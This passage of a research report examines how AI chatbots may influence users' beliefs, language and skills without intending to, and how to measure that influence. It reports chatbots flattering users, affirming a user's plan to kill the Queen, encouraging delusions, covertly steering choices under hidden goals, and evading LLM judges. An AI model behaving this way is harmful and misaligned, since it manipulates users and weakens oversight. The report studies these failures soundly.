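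Before releasing the update, the company ran its standard evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of users who still had the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

An A/B test has a control group, which conversation records lack, but OpenAI measured clicks, preferences and patterns of use, all of which a flattering model should improve. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the figures were good, and later called that decision wrong.

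The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said the model's replies had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It published no measurement of what users came to believe or do, so the episode is evidence about how training and testing can fail, and only indirectly about influence on people.

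OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let such problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Users may not welcome every improvement, however. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* describes a backlash in August 2025 against GPT-5, which was less sycophantic. OpenAI then said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier".

### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

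Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more than people did. If chatbot users start to say it in conversation, they have probably picked up a habit that nobody meant to teach them. Written text is poor evidence of such a habit because a chatbot may have written it.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in speech. In the current version, they analysed about 737,000 hours of podcasts that a classifier judged to be unscripted. They identified the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often by comparing scientific abstracts written by people with versions that ChatGPT had edited.

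The baseline is a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose use had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mixture estimates how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had not appeared. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing the word was about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. The share was about 30% above the estimate in education and business podcasts, although the education result narrowly missed statistical significance. In sports podcasts, it was slightly below the estimate.

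Other words besides "delve" were affected. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their baselines, 13 of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release date and found no comparable change.

The timing makes a general drift in vocabulary an unlikely explanation. A more serious one is that some speakers were reading from notes that ChatGPT had written. The classifier was right about 90% of the time. If a tenth of the episodes it accepted were really scripted, "delve" would have to appear in them more than five times as often as before for those episodes alone to produce a 44% rise. That is a large increase, but perhaps not impossible for scripts written by a chatbot that overused the word.

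Yakura and colleagues tested the mechanism separately in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. So a short conversation can change people's choice of words, at least for a few minutes, but the experiment can't show how much of the change in podcasts came about this way. ChatGPT may also have influenced speakers less directly, if they picked up "delve" from articles written with it or from one another.

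Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the baseline. By then OpenAI had made GPT-4o free to use, and people increasingly recognised the word as a sign of AI writing. Some speakers may have begun to avoid it, since its use should have fallen only to about the baseline if they had just stopped picking it up from chatbots. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have remained more common.

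### Go players after superhuman programs

The board game Go offers a better measure of skill, because programs can now evaluate the quality of a move. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals later began to study with programs stronger than themselves. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen.

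Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that were new to the recorded games, and these new moves became better on average. AlphaGo's developers built it to win, not to improve its opponents, though the players who studied such programs did intend to learn from them.

The study compares professionals' play before and after the programs appeared, so other changes in training or competition could have contributed to the improvement. Using a program to score moves is also a problem, because a player who memorises a similar program's favourite opening will score well whether or not they understand it. The increase in new moves doesn't rule this out, since a memorised move is also new the first time a professional plays it. Even so, players normally have to choose their moves without a program's help, so the improvement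 at least carries over into unaided play.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the clinical study of doctors who had used AI to detect tumours. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a separate trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

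Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change detectably.

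The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. The researchers still found a clear fall after adjusting for age and sex.

Workload may be the strongest alternative explanation. In a comment republished by the Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the health-AI researcher Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, and said the extra work might explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. Comparing the doctors with colleagues at similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped test these explanations.

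The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. Regression to the mean could explain this pattern if some of those centres had just had an unusually good three months.

A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who had also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which don't require laboratory confirmation, instead of adenomas. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the doctors were less likely to find a growth after using AI than before.

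| Doctors | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients while they had AI, so it helped them at the time. After adjustment, they later detected polyps without AI at about the same rate as before. A few of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase, which limits what their results can show.

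The result for the experienced Norwegian doctors makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely for them, but it doesn't show that the Polish finding was wrong. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, and may have become less watchful on the days without it. That would be reliance on the system, which might fade after its removal, rather than a loss of skill. The two studies also used different AI systems and counted different growths. Missing small adenomas, for example, would not have affected the Norwegian measure.

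Training might matter as well. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and reported better results for those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, differences in individual ability could explain this.

### Delusions that developed during chatbot use

In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", a Replika companion chatbot. It said it was impressed when he described himself as an assassin, and called his plan "very wise". Doctors later judged that he had psychosis, a loss of contact with reality.

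*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025), a philosophical analysis, uses this case to argue that a person and a chatbot can sustain a delusion together. Osler draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend to the tools and people it relies on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memory. Osler imagines him using a chatbot instead. If the chatbot invents a museum and lists it among his favourites, Otto may come to "remember" a place that doesn't exist.

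In Chail's case, the false belief came from the user. Osler thinks the chatbot served both as a notebook, where Chail could store and develop his plans, and as something he could treat as another person, whose agreement made a private belief seem shared. People often check what is real by asking someone else, and a friend, unlike the chatbot, might have expressed alarm. Osler adds that a user can treat a chatbot this way without thinking it is conscious.

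This account explains how agreement could strengthen a delusion, and it fits the escalating conversations in the Claude records. But a philosophical analysis of one case cannot show that Chail would have stayed at home without Sarai, since he was ill and might have made the same plans in a diary.

In another case, a 26-year-old woman came to believe, while using ChatGPT, that she could bring back her dead brother through a digital version of him. Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) quotes a message from her saved conversations: "You’re not crazy. You’re at the edge of something." A record like this can show that the chatbot encouraged a delusion, and sometimes whether the user or the chatbot raised an idea first, but not whether she would have become ill anyway.

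*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin et al., 2026) notes that clinicians have begun to describe delusions whose onset or content seems closely linked to long conversations with language models. Many more users report milder changes, such as stronger convictions or experiences that feel like revelations. Morrin and colleagues are interested in how adjustable AI behaviours might affect belief. This focus makes the cases more useful to researchers, because they can vary a chatbot's behaviour but not a patient's history.

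Case reports can't show how often any of this happens. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 people develop psychosis each year whether or not they use chatbots. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so about 160,000 of them would become ill in a year by coincidence. Many would probably mention their delusions to a chatbot, and the chatbot would sometimes agree. Journalists and doctors could therefore find hundreds of striking cases even if chatbots caused none. Most cases never reach a journal or a newspaper, so hundreds of reports would also be consistent with chatbots causing many thousands of cases.

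The Claude records do not provide the missing rate, because they count conversations, not people, and one person may account for many conversations. They also don't include diagnoses. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, there is too little research to tell whether these delusions are a new phenomenon or a new outlet for existing psychotic tendencies. Researcher Stevie Chancellor told the magazine that both could be true, since AI can set off a decline in someone already prone to delusions.

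*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines long conversations of this kind instead of relying on people's recollections. A related preprint, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), uses records from people who showed delusional thinking to model how user and chatbot influence each other, and how that influence accumulates and decays. Dohnány and colleagues have simulated the same kind of mutual reinforcement, and models fitted to real conversations can test whether the simulated pattern occurs in practice. But if everyone in the records showed delusional thinking, the records can't be used to estimate how often similar conversations end harmlessly.

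## How to test for influence without assuming intent

Determining whether a chatbot influenced someone takes up to four tests, one for each question in the table. A conversation record is not enough. None of the tests depends on whether the system meant to influence anyone.

| Question | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person change? | Measure beliefs or skills before and after, with a control group that answers the same questions | What caused the change, unless chance decided who was in each group |
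| Did the system cause it? | Randomly assign people to the system or to a chosen alternative | Whether everyone would have got the same output |
| Did the system's adaptation to the person cause it? | Vary what the user seems to believe or know, then compare adapted and unadapted output | Why the system adapts |
| Did training reward it? | Change the feedback, retrain, and check whether the behaviour persists | Whether the system has anything like a mind |

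### Did the person change?

A test that asks people only which side they are on misses anyone who becomes more or less sure without changing sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured both which side people took and how sure they were. In the study, 304 people in the United States rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, which they could not leave at 50. After rating each statement, they read an AI reply and rated the statement again. The researchers controlled how much detail each reply gave, how confident it sounded and, for the opinions, which side it took.

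Wu and colleagues call a change of side a belief switch. Their other measure, belief shift, is how far someone moved towards the AI's side:

belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

Belief is scored from −50 to +50, and a is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. A participant who starts at +20, reads a reply against the statement and drops to +5 has a belief shift of −1 × (5 − 20) = 15, but no belief switch.

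Participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases and moved towards it without switching in another 37.7%, so counting only switches would have missed most of the movement. It would also have missed that replies in a highly confident tone produced a larger average shift than hesitant ones (13.2 points compared with 10.6), because they did not detectably increase switching. Replies in a neutral tone increased switching and produced the largest shift, 15.6 points.

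In 19.3% of cases people moved away from the AI's side. Some of them had misunderstood the reply, so not all of these moves show resistance. When asked which side the AI had taken, participants were wrong 9.8% of the time. Three-quarters of these misreadings counted as moves away from the AI, compared with 13% of the other cases. Someone who wrongly thinks the AI agrees with them may grow surer of their view, and the formula scores that change as negative. When Wu and colleagues used the side people thought the AI had taken, moves away fell to 12.2%. The AI's actual stance is still the right one for measuring a reply's effect on people, and the perceived stance helps explain that effect.

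Some of the remaining moves away may be ordinary variation in people's answers. Nobody in the experiment rated the claims twice without seeing an AI reply, so we can't tell how many.

The formula also requires the AI to take a side, but default output often doesn't, at least not openly. If an answer about a wealth tax looks balanced, a researcher can instead measure how far people's views move in a fixed direction, such as towards the tax, and compare that with the change in a control group. For a sycophantic chatbot, the researcher should also measure how far people's views are from the middle of the scale.

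### Did the system cause the change?

Regression to the mean can look like influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had chatbots argue against each participant's initial position, unless it was near the middle of the scale. A drift back to the middle would therefore look like persuasion, so they rely on comparisons between randomly assigned groups and don't treat the before-to-after change as a clean estimate.

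The opinion task in Wu and colleagues' experiment had no control group, but it largely avoids this problem because the AI was equally likely to support or oppose a participant's initial view. A drift back to the middle therefore counted as movement towards the AI about half the time and away from it the other half. Such drift cannot easily explain the average shift of 10.9 points on opinions.

Even so, an identical argument in a newspaper might have had the same effect, so what researchers can conclude about the system depends on what the comparison group did.

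- **No AI:** the comparison gives the whole effect of using the system, including the effect of spending time on the topic.
- **A chat about something else:** this removes the effect of talking to a chatbot and leaves the effect of what it said about the topic.
- **A search engine or an encyclopedia:** this shows what difference it makes to use a chatbot instead, but not whether both sources moved people.
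- **Another version of the same system:** this isolates one design decision, and is often what a developer most needs to know.

An experiment can use more than one of these, as the British trial on political facts did.

### Did adapting to the person cause it?

The first step doesn't require human subjects. A researcher sends a model the same question many times and changes only a sentence about the user, such as "I've always thought the Seattle strike was justified" or "I've always thought the Seattle strike was reckless". Replies vary even when the prompt is identical, so the researcher has to check that the two sets of replies differ from each other more than replies within each set do. The researcher can also vary how much the user seems to know, as in the experiment that gave hens chicks with different feeding habits.

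If the replies do differ, the next step is to test whether the difference affects readers. One way is to write a reply for each of several hundred participants, based on their stated views, and give half of them their own reply. The other half receive replies written for one another, assigned at random. Both groups then read the same kinds of text, and differ only in whether the text was written for the person reading it. Psychologists use a similar design called a yoked control. This test suits summaries and recommendations better than long conversations, where replies written for somebody else would soon stop making sense.

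Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used a design that works for conversations. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. In some randomly assigned conditions, GPT-4o received a profile of the user's background, values and personality. Comparing these conditions with the others isolates the effect of the profile. It doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation within the conversation, because in every condition GPT-4o could respond to what people typed.

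The researchers also deliberately introduced influence in four of the six conditions by giving GPT-4o a hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on it. Only the other two conditions, one with a profile and one without, are relevant to unintended influence.

### Did training reward it?

A chatbot might agree with users because agreement earned good ratings, or because it learned from text in which people are polite to each other. To tell these apart, a developer can train two copies of the same starting model. One learns from users' real ratings. The other learns from the same ratings shuffled among the replies, so that they no longer indicate which replies users liked. If only the first copy becomes more agreeable, the ratings caused the change. If both are equally agreeable, the cause is probably something they share, such as the original text.

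OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it made the model sycophantic. Retraining the model with every change except the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks would have given an estimate of how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy.

A further test distinguishes a reward for agreeing with users from a reward for changing their beliefs. A researcher can retrain the model with simulated users whose beliefs cannot change, keeping the same rule for rating replies. Flattery should persist because it still earns good ratings, but a tactic that earned good ratings only by changing users' beliefs should disappear.

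Retraining a commercial model is expensive, and usually only its developer can do it. Outsiders can retrain smaller models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, as researchers did when they trained Llama and Gemma on simulated approval. Large commercial models might respond differently.

The retraining test is close to some formal accounts of intent, but a developer can act on the result without accepting any of them. All four tests use only outputs, ratings and people's answers, and the results would be the same whether or not the system had conscious experience.

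### How many people a test needs

A small experiment will usually miss a small effect. To compare two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the statistical power).

| Effect size (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
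| 0.35 | 130 |
| 0.28 | 200 |
| 0.14 | 800 |
| 0.07 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, planned for a d of 0.35 and also arrived at 130 per group. The default history summaries had a d of 0.14, which requires about 800 per group. If the 1,912 participants in the history summary experiment were split evenly among its four texts, each group had about 480 people and a little under a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Detecting an additional effect of adaptation half as large (d = 0.07) would take 3,200 per group.

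Asking people for their opinion beforehand reduces the required sample size, because it lets researchers subtract much of the variation between individuals. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the sample size falls by 64%, from 800 to about 290. However, people may feel committed to their first answer, though this is less likely if they gave it some weeks earlier.

Small effects become easier to detect if they build up. If each conversation moves people by d = 0.02, detecting the shift after one conversation would take about 39,000 people per group. If 90% of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation, the total levels off at 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.20, which an experiment with about 390 people per group could detect. If only half survives, the total levels off at 0.04, and the experiment would need about 9,800 people per group.

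Finding no effect after one session is weak evidence about daily use. Multiplying a one-session effect by the number of conversations could be just as misleading, since most of the effects in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots did not build up. Some evidence also suggests that people become easier to influence during a session. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the shift towards the AI grew by 0.15 points with each claim, or about 3.5 points over the session, even though each claim was new. A long trial with a final test some time after the last conversation would be more informative than a very large short trial.

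### Asking users whether they were influenced

Experiments on this scale are slow and expensive. Asking users whether they were influenced would be easier, but they can report it only if they notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how often people do. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each participant, a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

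Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no steering.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
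| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When instructed to persuade, the chatbot more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, yet only 22.3% noticed any steering. Those who noticed usually named the right books. When the system only changed the order of the books, few people reported steering, and they did little better than chance at identifying which books it favoured. User complaints can therefore reveal blatant influence, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that there was none.

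The researchers planted all of this influence. An unplanned slant would probably be harder to notice, since it need not involve a sales pitch.

Self-reports are somewhat more accurate when people know exactly which reply they are judging. Wu and colleagues had participants rate the AI's influence on them after each claim. On average, they rated hesitant replies as the least influential and neutral ones as the most, which matches the order of the measured shifts. Such ratings may help a developer rank replies, but they don't measure the size of an effect and can be wrong, as in the experiment with moving dots.

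### Warnings and AI literacy

Measuring influence would be less urgent if warnings reliably protected people, but the warnings about slanted autocomplete and the labels on sycophantic chatbots mostly failed. Orchinik and Rand had more success with a short "AI literacy" paragraph, which explained that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that models may have motives other than accuracy and may present information selectively.

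Two experiments with 3,208 Americans tested the warning paragraph. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, discussed housing policy in one, and the newer Grok 4.5 discussed various political topics in the other. Both models had instructions to change the participant's mind. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for did not make the warning work better.

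The size of this benefit is less certain than the percentage makes it seem. Combining the experiments in points instead of percentages gives a reduction of 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Views in the groups without a warning changed by 8.4 points on average, but the uncertainty range is 0.5 to 16.3 points, and some of the change may be drift. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The warning may have worked here because the chatbots usually argued against the participant's own position, which gave people a reason to look for flaws that a sycophantic reply would not. The warning was also about models instructed to persuade, and it might be less effective against unintended slant. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI overall, but did not test whether the warning also made people dismiss accurate information.

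Smith and colleagues tried warning people during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small 2026 model. For about half of them, the screen highlighted manipulative phrases from the third reply onwards and explained what goal each might serve. This group's beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants who saw no highlights.

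Smith and colleagues first tried to identify the chatbot's tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). To produce the highlights, they then had the chatbot write down its tactic before each reply. A system with an accidental slant has no such plan to write down, and a deployed product's plan, if it had one, would not normally be available.

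### Automated audits of output

Having a language model check chatbots' replies for manipulation would be much cheaper than running experiments. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well this works. They defined ten patterns, such as promoting a brand, claiming false authority or flattering the user, and called each a "hidden intention", even if nobody put it there on purpose. They then had small language models reply to 4,000 prompts. Half the replies contained one of these patterns.

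The researchers used other models to judge the replies. These judges did reasonably well when told which pattern to look for, but an auditor of a real product seldom knows the pattern in advance. The table shows how four judges did when asked only whether a reply was manipulative. It also gives the estimated share of flagged replies that would be manipulative if only 1% of all replies were.

| Judge | Manipulative replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Correct flags if 1% are manipulative |
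|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5% |

The low figures in the last column follow from Bayes' rule. In 10,000 replies, 100 would be manipulative, and GPT-5.4 would catch 73 of them. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 harmless replies (10%), so only 73 of its 1,063 flags would be correct. GPT-5.4 is much newer than the other models but no better overall. It raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more real cases.

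Srivastav and colleagues consider this a best case for detection, because they planted obvious examples in single replies. Auditing each reply separately is also badly suited to latent bias. One accurate summary of a strike may look reasonable, and the slant shows only across many summaries. Comparing replies to users with different stated beliefs is more promising, because the researcher only has to show that the replies differ, not decide which ones are manipulative.

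### Predicting belief change from a transcript

Knowing whether a reply is manipulative isn't enough to tell whether it will persuade anyone. Shen and colleagues compared scores from several automated tests for manipulation with how much people's beliefs changed on a 100-point scale. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated weakly with the change (0.14). The other scores, including those for truthfulness and manipulative language, had almost no correlation with it.

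The researchers then gave four models the transcript and the person's initial belief, and asked them to predict the final belief. The correlation between predicted and actual change in belief ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and was highest for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Adding the person's age, personality and other details made little difference.

These correlations are well above chance, but the individual predictions were poor. GPT-4o's root-mean-square error was 20 points. Always guessing the average change would have given an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes, and Llama-3.1-70B did no better than that.

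Such errors would partly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a consistent bias would not. GPT-4o underestimated the change by 1.3 points on average, and Llama overestimated it by 2.8. With a standard deviation of 22, a d of 0.14 is about 3 points, so the bias can be nearly as large as the effect a developer is looking for. Comparing two versions of a chatbot would remove the bias only if it was the same for both, which is doubtful when their styles differ.

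Researchers built the influence into most of these conversations. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate where the influence was easiest to see, with a correlation of 0.54 with the actual change when the chatbot had a user profile and a harmful goal. All four models' predictions were least accurate when the chatbot had a profile and a benign goal, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.34. Unintended influence may be more like that case. For now, predictions seem most useful for choosing which conversations or model versions to test on people.

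### What a law based on effects would have to prove

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain techniques that have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Because of the "or", a regulator who can prove this effect doesn't also have to prove that anyone intended it. *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act*, from the legal newsletter ailawdecoded, quotes the European Commission's guidelines, under which the ban can apply even if neither the provider of the system nor the organisation using it intended the distortion.

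But the effect alone is not enough for a practice to be prohibited. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists several conditions that must all hold. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, adds that the distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.

| Condition | Evidence that would help to prove it |
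|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Its output, and how this changes with the user or the training feedback |
| Their objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | A randomised comparison of what people do, if the case rests on effect |
| People are appreciably less able to make an informed decision | Tests of what people knew and noticed when they decided |
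| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Measured losses or injuries, or good grounds to expect them |

According to the law firm Freshfields, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

The word "purposefully" in the first condition may matter most for unintended influence. An accidental slant could change people's behaviour without being a purposefully manipulative technique. It might still count as deceptive if "purposefully" does not also modify "deceptive". LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

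The history summaries would fall well short of a violation, because they were accurate and the experiment measured opinions rather than behaviour. The persuasive bookseller comes closer, since it changed what people chose and few of them noticed, but choosing a different free book is at most a minor harm.

That experiment also shows how evidence about a group can tell us about an individual. Of the people using the chatbot that only showed sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to persuade. Therefore, at least 56% of those who chose a sponsored book in the second group would have chosen differently without those instructions (61.2 minus 26.8, divided by 61.2). For any one of them, the persuasion more likely than not made the difference. If the figures had been 50% and 52%, the same calculation would give only 4%, even if the experiment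 was large enough to prove that the effect was real.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say that providers must not release AI systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. For example, they expect the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to take proportionate measures such as safe design, technical safeguards and user control. Randomised tests before release would help a provider find out whether those measures work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is partly why the guidelines say the bans should be interpreted narrowly.

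Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but he argues that a chatbot could worsen someone's mental health over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. No single conversation would show a material distortion. To prove such a distortion, a regulator would need evidence from people who had used the chatbot, or a chosen alternative, for a similar length of time.
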